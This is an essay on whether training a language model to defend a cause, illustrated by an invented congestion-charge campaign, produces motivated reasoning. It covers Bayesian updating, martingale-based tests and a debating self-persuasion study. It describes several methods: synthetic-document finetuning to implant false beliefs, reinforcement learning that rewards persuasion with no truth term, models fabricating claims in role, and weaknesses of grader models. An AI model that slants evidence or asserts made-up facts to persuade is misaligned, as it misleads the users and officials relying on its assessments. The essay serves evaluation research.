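# Training a Model to Rebut Criticism of a Cause, and the Risk of Motivated Reasoning

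## What is an advocacy-tuned model, and what would count as motivated reasoning in it?

An advocacy-tuned model is a large language model whose training rewards or demonstrates defending one position against objections. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of human writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and other organisations can continue that training for their own purposes. A company, party or charity, for example, may want a model that answers criticism of its position patiently and at any hour. The worry is that this training also changes how the model treats evidence against the position, even when nobody has asked for a defence. Psychologists have long studied a similar habit in people, which they call motivated reasoning.

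In an invented example, a transport campaign wants a city to keep its congestion charge, the fee drivers pay to enter the centre. Residents object that the charge hurts low-paid commuters, reduces trade for shops, and only moves traffic to the ring road. Campaign staff collect several thousand such objections, write a good reply to each, and train a model on the objections and replies. One of the campaign's regular claims is that the charge has made the air cleaner. A university group then compares two years of air-quality readings from inside the zone with readings from similar cities that have no charge, and reports no fall in pollution.

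The model's answer should depend on who is asking and for what purpose. Suppose a resident on the campaign's website, who knows whose website it is, asks whether the new study defeats the case for the charge. The model might truthfully point out that the study used only six monitors inside the zone, or it might accept the result and turn to faster buses. A decent human spokesperson would do either. Suppose a council official then asks the same model to set the campaign aside and estimate how likely it is that the charge reduced pollution. The study should count toward that estimate. If the model gave 80% before reading the study and gives 80% afterwards, with the same remark about six monitors, that suggests motivated reasoning but doesn't prove it, since six monitors may really be too few.

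The resident is dealing with the model in role, which means it is arguing the cause on request. The official wants the model's own assessment, which is an answer out of role. The study is disconfirming evidence, meaning that researchers are more likely to get its result if the favoured claim is false than if it is true.

### Ways to make a model argue a side

The easiest way to make a model argue for a cause is with a prompt, a written instruction placed before the conversation, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. However, a prompted model often reveals the prompt's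 influence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the prompt of a small open model. When the model went along with them, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

Finetuning goes further by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The trainer shows the model chosen examples, in this case objections each followed by a reply to imitate, and the adjustment makes those replies more probable. The transport campaign finetuned its model this way. Finetuning may not make a model more persuasive, however. Hackenburg and colleagues finetuned on 9,000 of their most persuasive dialogues and found no significant gain in persuasiveness.

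Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on documents that take a claim for granted instead of arguing for it. The trainer generates thousands of these documents and trains the model to predict their text, as it once learned to predict ordinary web pages. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They had a model turn the description into news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed 40,000 of these with as many ordinary web documents. For the campaign, the equivalent would be council reports and newspaper stories that treat cleaner air after a congestion charge as a known fact.

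With reinforcement learning the trainer supplies no model answers. The model produces several attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had a small model play the prosecutor in historical London trials while a second model played a juror. The juror reported a probability of conviction after each of three speeches, and the reward was

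reward = (final probability − starting probability) + 0.1 × (score for correct format).

That sum has no term for whether the prosecutor's statements were true. A campaign could train a model the same way, with a simulated resident in place of the juror. Hackenburg and colleagues tried an intermediate method in which the model drafts at least twelve replies at each turn and a separate scoring model picks the one it predicts will persuade most. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by about 2.3 percentage points, without any reward-based change to the weights of the model that writes the replies.

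### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The standard account of motivated reasoning is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). She defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People may want an accurate answer, whatever it is, or they may want a particular answer, which Kunda calls a directional goal. Accuracy goals lead people to use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate, while directional goals lead them to use the methods most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Directional goals bias the search for evidence, because people recall and combine facts and rules that favour the conclusion without noticing that a different goal would have led them to recall other facts.

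On Kunda's account, though, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Her best illustration is an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. They recruited supporters and opponents of capital punishment and gave each person two studies with different methods, one finding that executions deter crime and the other finding the opposite. Participants criticized the methods of the unwelcome study more harshly, complaining of small samples and missing controls, and the two groups' views ended up further apart than they began.

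The experimenters supplied the methodological criticisms themselves. Participants who had read a single study but had not yet received the criticisms moved towards its conclusion, whatever their starting view. Kunda interprets this to mean that people reject unwelcome evidence if they can refute it and otherwise accept it. A model trained on objection-and-reply pairs has, in effect, been given its rebuttals in advance. If the need for a plausible justification constrains models at all, this training should loosen that constraint, because it supplies many such justifications.

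Kunda also took seriously the rival explanation that people may distrust an unwelcome study because it conflicts with what they already had reason to believe, whether or not they want it to be wrong. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article on its dangers to women, but consumption made no such difference among men. Since men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, this suggests that motive played a part. How much suspicion a prior belief can justify is a separate question, which we can work out more exactly with probability theory.

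### Applying the term to a model

None of this obviously applies to a system that may want nothing. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to avoid this problem with the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system really does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this adds very little, because a model's quasi-beliefs flip as soon as it is told to play a villain. The term may therefore describe only a prediction about what fits the conversation.

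The objection is fair for a good deal of model behaviour, but not all of it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that training had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The models then became much less likely to affirm claims they had been given in a prompt. They mostly still affirmed claims learned from synthetic documents, except those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. So some dispositions persist when the context pushes against them, and we can measure which ones. The term "stated belief" is enough for this purpose. It means the answer or probability a model gives to a neutral question, and implies nothing about inner experience.

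The motive can be understood just as modestly. Kunda declined to say how the mind represents motives, so her account does not depend on feelings. For a model, whatever in its training or prompt favours one conclusion serves as the motive. Motivated reasoning is then reasoning steered toward a conclusion fixed in advance, by stressing what supports it and playing down what counts against it. Howe and Carroll (2025) adopt nearly this version of Kunda's idea in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*.

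Researchers have looked for such steering in the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before their final answer. This text sometimes leaves out what actually drove the answer, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning is a different fault, because the chain of thought could accurately record a process that was slanted from the start.

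Thousands of such texts are too many to read by hand, so researchers now commonly have one model grade another's. Howe and Carroll gave a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a description of motivated reasoning and asked it to score each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers then scored 50 by hand. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. This agreement is decent, but all 50 came from one of the study's five training conditions. Howe and Carroll also tried a smaller grader, the same size as the model under study, but abandoned it because it did so badly.

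Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, identify motivated reasoning by comparing a model's answers rather than by judging its prose. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint favouring some option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they label its reasoning motivated. If it picks that option both times, they label it aligned, and if it keeps its original answer against the hint, resistant. This definition is clear and doesn't require a theory of what models want. However, it also counts some reasonable behaviour as motivated, because one of the hints reports an expert's opinion, which is evidence. They are really concerned with cases where the hint changes the answer and the model then argues as if it had reached that answer without the hint.

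The same logic applies to an advocacy-tuned model, with training in place of the hint. The campaign can keep a copy of its model from before the tuning, which no psychologist can do with a person, and give both copies the university group's study. It can also write a second version of the study with the same six monitors but the opposite result. Kunda recommended both comparisons for studying people, either giving the same message to people with opposite goals or giving opposite messages to people with the same goal.

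### What the training might change

Tuning a model to defend a cause could change several parts of its behaviour, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

| What might change | How to observe it | In the congestion-charge case |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in role | Ask the model to argue the cause | Residents get fuller and sharper replies |
| Answers out of role | Ask a neutral question | "Did the charge cut pollution?" now gets "yes", where it used to get "unclear" |
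| Stated confidence | Ask for probabilities and compare them with outcomes | The model gives 90% to claims that hold 60% of the time |
| Response to new evidence | Ask for a probability, supply a study, ask again | The figure hardly moves for the unwelcome study but jumps for its twin |

Of these changes, only a change in how the model responds to new evidence counts as dismissing disconfirming evidence. The others can occur without it. After tuning, the model might rate the clean-air claim at 85% when out of role, up from 70%, and that shift may be unjustified. But if the study then lowers the estimate about as much as a study of that quality should, the model is not dismissing the evidence, and it can still be corrected even if its starting estimate was wrong.

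A fierce rebuttal in role also doesn't settle whether the model's reasoning is motivated. When the model tells a resident about the six monitors, it is doing the job the campaign gave it, and this may be harmless if what it says is true and the resident knows it speaks for the campaign. But what it says may not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked some 466,000 factual claims from their conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Bad arguments in role are a problem in their own right, but we can't tell from them what the same model would say to the council official.

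Confidence needs a yardstick. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true: of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% hold. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so a lower score is better. Say ten cities brought in a charge and pollution fell in six of them. A model that gives every city the same probability of a fall would score:

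- at 90%: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33
- at 60%: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24
- at 50%: (6 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25

A model that answers 90% for every city scores worse than one that always answers 50%. Answering 60% for every city is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because it doesn't distinguish between cities; a model that gave 90% to the six successes and 10% to the four failures would score 0.01. An evaluator would want to ask about both the cause and unrelated matters, since a model could be well calibrated on chemistry and geography but not on road pricing. A good score on either set would not rule out that the model dismisses evidence, because a model that answers 60% for every city might still answer 60% after reading a decisive study of one of them.

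### Sycophancy, plain error and lying

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user because the user holds or wants a view, so its direction depends on who is asking. The bias at issue here favors the cause whoever is asking. The two look identical when the user supports the charge, but when the user is an angry motorist, a sycophantic model gives way while a model with a fixed slant keeps defending the charge. Training a model to resist pushback, as a cure for sycophancy, therefore doesn't by itself make it fairer to evidence.

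A model that is simply bad at reading tables will misread those that support a criticism of its cause about as often as those that don't. Motivated reasoning would produce more errors on the tables that support the criticism, so testing the model on both kinds shows which fault it has.

Lying is harder to define, but the natural test is whether the model asserts as fact something it would call false out of role. Arguing an assigned side does not count as lying if everyone understands that the side was assigned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, allows this exception even in a strict personal code of honesty, and cites Anthropic's phrase for such speech, "performative assertions". The exception would not cover an invented monitor reading, because the resident takes the reading as a report about the city.

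Wei and colleagues ran a version of the test on their prosecutors. They extracted claims that the models had made up and asked the models whether each was true, either in a fresh conversation or by reopening the trial just before the model made the claim. They took it as evidence of deception if a model called its own claim false, and of honest error if it called the claim true. The models called more of their made-up claims true when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of what looks like lying in an advocate may therefore be a failure to check, which gets worse when the model is in role. For the congestion-charge model, this is a reason to ask the official's question both in a fresh conversation and at the end of a long argument with a resident, and to record both answers.

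## When is it a mistake to reject contrary evidence?

The model kept telling the council official 80% after it read the university study. To judge whether that was right, we need to know how far the study should have moved the estimate, and whether the model would have been as critical of a study with the opposite result.

### How far one study should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The rule is:

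odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that studies like the university group's miss a real improvement 20% of the time and, when the charge does nothing, show an apparent improvement 30% of the time because of weather or chance. A null result (no measured fall in pollution) then has probability 0.2 if the charge works and 0.7 if it does nothing. It multiplies the odds that the charge works by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The odds drop from 4 to about 1.14, and belief drops from 0.80 to about 0.53.

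Suppose the six monitors leave an even chance that the study is uninformative, meaning that its result doesn't depend on whether the charge works, and that uninformative studies report a null result 45% of the time. A null result then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.325 if the charge works, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575 if it doesn't. The odds that the charge works fall only to 2.26, and belief to about 0.69. A reader with this doubt is right to lower their belief less than half as much as one who trusts the study.

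*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) presents a general model of such readers. The reader assigns some probability to the process that supposedly produced the evidence and the rest to an alternative process, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. To an observer, this reader seems to underreact to evidence, but the reasoning is sound given the doubt. Surprising evidence can also make the reader doubt its source more. For example, an email in which a colleague asks for money is so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam.

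The same holds for surprising studies. By the figures above, a reader at 0.80 who sees a null result should raise the probability that the study is worthless from 50% to 60%. If the study instead reports a fall in pollution, the reader should lower that probability from 50% to 44%. So supporters and opponents of the charge can each honestly rate the study they disagree with as worse, even when two studies differ only in their results. Lord, Ross and Lepper observed people rating unwelcome research more harshly in their capital punishment experiment, but that alone doesn't prove bias.

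### Discounting only the bad news

The fault appears when a reader applies the discount to null results and takes favourable ones at face value. A reported fall in pollution has probability 0.8 if the charge works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so at face value it raises belief from 0.80 to 0.91. With the discount it raises belief to 0.86. Here are three readers who all start at 0.80:

| How the reader treats studies | Belief after a null result | Belief after a reported fall | Average |
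|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both kinds | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Discounts both kinds | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Discounts only null results | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The averages weight each outcome by the probability the reader should give it before seeing the result. If studies are sound, a reader who starts at 0.80 should expect a null result with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and the first row averages 0.30 × 0.53 + 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.80. If half of all studies are uninformative, null results come 37.5% of the time, and the second row also averages 0.80. The third row uses the 30% figure. At 37.5%, its average would be 0.83, still too high.

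The first two averages have to come out at 0.80. Write H for the claim and r for a possible result. Bayes' rule puts belief after r at P(H) × P(r if H) / P(r). To take the average, multiply by P(r), which cancels, and add up over all possible results:

average later belief = P(H) × [P(null if H) + P(fall if H)] = P(H) × 1 = P(H)

This is the martingale property: a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals the present belief. A reader who expects the next study, on average, to raise the estimate should have raised it already. The one-sided reader breaks this rule only by using probabilities that can't all be right. If a charge works, this reader assigns a probability of 0.325 to a null result and 0.8 to a reported fall, which add up to 1.125.

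The property describes an average over the reader's own uncertainty, which differs from the average for a given state of the world. If the charge works and studies are sound, the one-sided reader ends up at 0.87 on average, against 0.84 for the reader who trusts both kinds. If the charge does nothing, the figures are 0.76 and 0.65. Both readers move in the right direction, but the one-sided reader moves much less when the belief is wrong.

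The gap grows with more studies. Suppose the charge does nothing and ten sound, independent studies produce the expected mix of seven null results and three favourable ones. The estimate of the reader who trusts both kinds of result falls from 0.80 to about 0.01, and that of the reader who discounts both falls to 0.23. The reader who discounts only null results is still at 0.58, and could sincerely say that each of the seven null results lowered the estimate.

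People who move further apart after seeing the same evidence aren't necessarily reasoning badly. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, a paper in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that this can happen to two ideally rational agents, and that even an infinite stream of shared evidence doesn't necessarily prevent it. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that the polarization Lord, Ross and Lepper reported can't be called irrational, because it is consistent with Bayesian updating. But consistency with some set of prior beliefs shows only that the participants might have been rational.

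In Noor and Yang's model, readers who share the same doubts about studies don't move in opposite directions after seeing a mixed pair of results. Readers do so only if they disagree about what a bad study would tend to find. In the congestion-charge example, after one null result and one reported fall, confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.75 for the reader who trusts both kinds of result and to 0.78 for the reader who discounts both. Only the one-sided reader becomes more confident, rising to 0.86.

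Noor and Yang's model also covers a reader who discounts results for and against a claim equally, but is wrong to, because the studies are all sound. If this reader's belief starts at 0.80, it rises to 0.81 on average, while the belief of a sceptic with the same doubts falls from 0.20 to 0.19. Noor and Yang call this confirmatory updating. A small, predictable drift toward what someone already believed may therefore come from mistaken but even-handed distrust rather than from favouring a conclusion.

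### Kripke's puzzle and Kelly's defence of scrutiny

In a 1972 talk, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument that seems to permit ignoring the other side's evidence, not just discounting it. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the argument line by line. Suppose I know some claim. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, since it points to something false. So I know that any evidence against the claim is misleading. If I know that an action will lead to something I want above all to avoid, I should resolve now not to do it. Accepting misleading evidence would make me lose a true belief or gain a false one. I should therefore resolve never to let evidence against the claim influence me.

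Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, but philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. Gilbert Harman argues that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. The same point holds for probabilities. Before the university study, a reader who is 80% confident that the charge works can give 86% to the statement "either there will be no null result, or it will be misleading", which is false only if the charge fails and the study finds a null result (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Once the null result arrives, the statement's probability falls to 53%, because the earlier confidence rested mostly on the chance that no null result would come.

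Kripke replied that he meant a resolution made before any such evidence arrives. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objected that Harman's answer doesn't explain why one should still take account of contrary evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. A student may know from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow without being in a position to know that a trustworthy friend who later reports a cancellation would be misleading her. On this view, ordinary knowledge never included a guarantee against all possible counterevidence. This seems the better answer because it also deals with Kripke's reply. The student has no basis for the resolution even in advance.

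*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead defends dogmatism about things a person knows, provided that the person cares only about avoiding error. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the transport campaign, which has a belief of 0.80 rather than knowledge. The paper also lists looking at evidence with a firm prior intention to refute it as one way of not being influenced by it. This does bear on the campaign, because training a model on a stock of objections and ready replies comes close to forming that intention for the model.

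Most people faced with unwelcome evidence look harder for something wrong with it, rather than ignoring it or discounting it by a fixed amount. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends this habit up to a point, using Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. Cebes is sure that people have no immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons like Kripke's dogmatist: the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and he doesn't look for it. In the other, the same suspicion makes him examine the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and he finds a real equivocation in it. His prior belief explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls.

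Kelly extends the defence to the search for other explanations. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival hypotheses one has thought of. A supporter of the charge who hears that pollution didn't fall may ask whether a large building site opened inside the zone that year. If one did, the null result is weaker evidence against the charge than it seemed. Kelly notes that scientists also spend far more effort on results that conflict with accepted theory than on results that fit it.

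People tend to look for other explanations of evidence only when it is unwelcome, and Kelly accepts that this leaves them with a slanted collection of flaws and explanations. Someone unaware of this habit may still hold reasonable beliefs, because facts they don't know about aren't part of their evidence. But anyone who learns of the habit should become less confident of the beliefs it has favoured.

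We can calculate the size of that correction. Suppose again that half of all studies are uninformative, and that close inspection always reveals which. A reader whose belief is at 0.80 inspects every null result and no favourable one. Sound null results lower belief to 0.53, and worthless ones leave it at 0.80. If the reader takes favourable results at face value, the average belief after one study is 0.83. If the reader allows for undetected flaws in those results, so that a favourable result raises belief only to 0.86, the average is exactly 0.80. Unequal scrutiny is therefore compatible with the martingale property, as long as the reader doesn't treat uninspected studies as if they had passed inspection.

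Kelly also argues against Lord, Ross and Lepper's suggestion that people may fairly give more weight to studies that agree with a well-founded belief. If people give less weight to whatever conflicts with their current view, two people with identical evidence will end up with different beliefs merely because they encountered it in a different order. This is a good objection to fixing each study's weight when it arrives and never revising it. It doesn't apply to a reader who discounts both kinds of result by Bayes' rule, because that reader's opinion of each study changes as others come in, and the final belief is the same in any order.

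### Arguments that come from one side

Kelly's second case matters more for an advocate's audience. In it, everything I know about a man named Leopold comes from you, and you tell me only what makes him look bad. My low opinion of him is reasonable until I learn that you have been leaving out the good, and then I have to adjust it.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much evidence the source had to choose from. Suppose the campaign shows the official one study that found a fall in pollution. If this was the only study, and the campaign would have shown it whatever it found, the official's belief that the charge works should rise from 0.80 to 0.91. But suppose the campaign had five sound, independent studies and would show one favourable result if it had any. The probability that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 if the charge works and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 if it doesn't, so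 belief should rise only to 0.83. If the campaign had found no favourable result among the five, belief should have fallen below 0.01.

The official usually has to guess the number of studies, but can still ask how likely it is that the advocate could have said this if the claim were false. Campaign staff wrote a reply to every objection they collected, good or bad, so the existence of a reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The content of the reply may still matter. If the model's reply is that the study had only six monitors, the official can check that, and the small number is as much a weakness as it would be if a critic of the charge had noticed it.

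This also applies to the model's own assessment. When the tuned model answers the official out of role, it readily produces many rebuttals but few criticisms because of how someone chose its training examples. A reasoner that accounted for this would give very little weight to how easily it produces rebuttals.

### Measuring predictable drift in language models

In a single case we usually can't tell a justified refusal to move from an unjustified one. Over many cases the martingale property gives us something to measure. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test for language models on it. The model under test writes out its reasoning on a question in separate steps. A second model, GPT-4o, gives a probability for the answer before it reads any of the reasoning, and a new one after each step. The researchers then take the belief before a step, b, and the change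 that follows, Δb, and fit a straight line across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A slope of zero means the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further, or fall less, than low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, the average change is 0.05 higher for a belief that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.3. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move toward the middle.

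He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from three domains. Some were forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events. Some were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine learning conference should accept a submitted paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned with no special prompt, with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. These combinations gave 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone, and the slope was positive in 51 of them.

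The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper decisions. The last average appears to have been calculated without minus signs. All three negative scores were for paper decisions, and the average is about 0.057 if their signs are kept. All three also came from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, which is odd because entrenchment should have been strongest there. These slopes cover a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer.

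Telling a model to be critical of itself barely helped. The average slope was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prompt to stick to its belief, and the margins of error overlap. Adding a sentence about open-mindedness to the prompt would therefore probably do little to keep a campaign's model fair.

More entrenched set-ups also made worse forecasts. Those with a slope near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The link held after He and colleagues controlled for model, prompt and style of reasoning. They didn't find it for paper acceptance decisions, which they suspect are too noisy to serve as right answers.

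The link with accuracy matters because a positive slope can appear even when a model updates correctly. The martingale property concerns the belief changes a reasoner should expect given its own probabilities, but the regression uses the changes that actually occur. Suppose an underconfident model gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time, then reads one sound study about each and updates perfectly. With the study probabilities used above, its beliefs move on average from 0.60 to 0.65 and from 0.40 to 0.35. The slope is about 0.5, far above anything He and colleagues measured. If underconfident initial beliefs explained their results, however, the set-ups with steeper slopes should not have been the ones with poorer forecasts. Underconfidence isn't ruled out, since reasoning did move beliefs slightly toward the truth overall, but it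 looks unlikely to be the main explanation for the forecasting results.

A more serious worry is that the test may measure the grader's beliefs instead of the model's. The instructions ask GPT-4o for its own probability as an independent observer, both before and after it reads the reasoning. A positive slope could therefore partly reflect that GPT-4o is easier to convince of what it already thought. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o's readings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on about 20 problems each. This shows that different readers respond to the text in similar ways, but not that their readings match the probability the model would give if asked.

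### Newer models and outside evidence

He and colleagues tested how models respond to their own reasoning, without new outside information, and their models are now well behind the best. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models and real data, found the opposite tendency. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction by choosing batches of experiments and seeing the results. After each batch, a grading model read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. The slopes were negative throughout, meaning that the models overreacted to the data. They did so most after the first batch, and even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels such as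 "Lamborghini" and "birch".

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Any random error in reading the first belief enters the regression twice, once in b and once, with the opposite sign, in Δb. An overestimate at the start therefore looks like a high belief that then fell. For a perfectly rational reasoner, whose true slope is zero, the measured slope comes out at

−σ² / (V + σ²)

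where σ² is the variance of the reading error and V the variance of the true beliefs. In a simulation with such a reasoner, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, and a correction that used the previous reading brought it close to zero. If the error in He and colleagues' readings behaved the same way, their positive slopes understate the entrenchment. Errors that persist from one reading to the next would behave differently, and a grader with firm opinions of its own might well make them.

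As a second test, Akke and colleagues compared how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational reasoner, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. For the reader who trusts both kinds of pollution study, both have an expected value of 0.061. For the one-sided reader, expected movement is 0.025 and the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.083, so this reader becomes much surer while hardly changing position. By contrast, the laboratory models' beliefs moved more than their loss of uncertainty could justify.

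Recent models still show entrenchment, however. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about rules that have exceptions, found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type when new information conflicted with earlier information. Extended thinking brought the bias close to zero in one model, Qwen3-32B, and another model's apparent lack of bias depended on the order of the questions. Whether a model keeps its first view too long or drops it too quickly thus seems to depend on the task, which is a reason to compare a tuned model with its untuned copy on the same questions rather than with a perfect reasoner.

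The Martingale Score could also miss bias in an advocacy-tuned model, because it detects drift toward what the model already believed, while a campaign's training would push beliefs toward the campaign's position, wherever they started. Noor and Yang treat these as separate biases. The reader who discounts only null results has the second kind. With sound studies, this reader moves on average from 0.20 to 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.56 and from 0.80 to 0.85. These changes have a slope of only about 0.02 against the starting belief, so the score would barely register the bias, even though the reader gains about five percentage points per study without good reason. The bias shows up in the average change, so to find it in a tuned model, a tester would have to word every question so that "yes" favours the sponsor, and check whether the answers rise.

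## Do people who argue for a side come to believe it?

The campaign's human staff are probably more confident than most residents that the congestion charge works. We can learn little from this about the effect of arguing for it, because people who like a policy are more likely to take a job defending it. An experimenter can separate the effect of arguing from this self-selection by assigning each person a side at random. If the two sides then give systematically different answers to the same question, at least one side must be biased, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

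### Self-persuasion at debating tournaments

Debating competitions already assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The tournaments used 19 motions, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union and the break-up of technology companies. In each debate, two pairs of speakers support the motion and two oppose it. They learn the motion and their side, prepare for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and argue for about an hour in front of experienced judges. The researchers surveyed them at the start of the tournament, after each preparation period, and after each debate, before the judges announced the result.

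Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true. For a motion regretting free movement, for example, they judged whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. They also estimated the probability that supporters of the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. They then divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side. Their chance of winning a cash prize on the probability questions was 1 minus the squared gap (the quantity a Brier score averages) between their answer and the truth. In theory, debaters did best by reporting what they believed.

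At the start of the tournament the two sides gave the same answers to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation they no longer did:

| Measure | Gap between sides after preparation | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only) |
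| Gift to charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

The two belief gaps are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The charity gap before the debate could easily be due to chance, but the gap afterwards was statistically significant.

Debaters knew their sides had been drawn at random, so the assignment was not evidence about the merits of the motion. Yet anyone who knew a debater's side could predict, on average, which way that debater's beliefs would move over the next 15 minutes. A rational reasoner's beliefs would not shift predictably like this, because they satisfy the martingale property.

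The effect is much smaller than those found in laboratories. Schwardmann and colleagues compared it with seven earlier studies, whose effects averaged 0.87 standard deviations. Their own three measures averaged 0.18, or 21% of that, and the two belief measures alone averaged 28% of it. They suspect the gap arises because journals favour large effects and laboratory researchers choose topics that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion. At the tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs ranged from 0.83 standard deviations for a motion on using private military companies against terrorism to −0.28 for one on seizing empty homes. The researchers attribute 62% of the variation between motions to real differences rather than sampling noise. An experiment on a single cause, such as a congestion charge, could therefore miss the effect or greatly exaggerate it.

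Listening to the other side for an hour didn't close the gap. The changes in the table are too uncertain to show whether it grew or shrank, although the study could easily have missed a fall of less than half. Debaters did take in opposing arguments, since the number they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on average. The debates also narrowed political differences. Before debating, people whose politics matched the motion leaned 4.6 points further than others towards factual claims that favoured it. Afterwards they leaned only 1.4 points further, perhaps because many of them had just argued against their own politics. On the second day of the online tournaments, the effect of the assigned side was still 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates.

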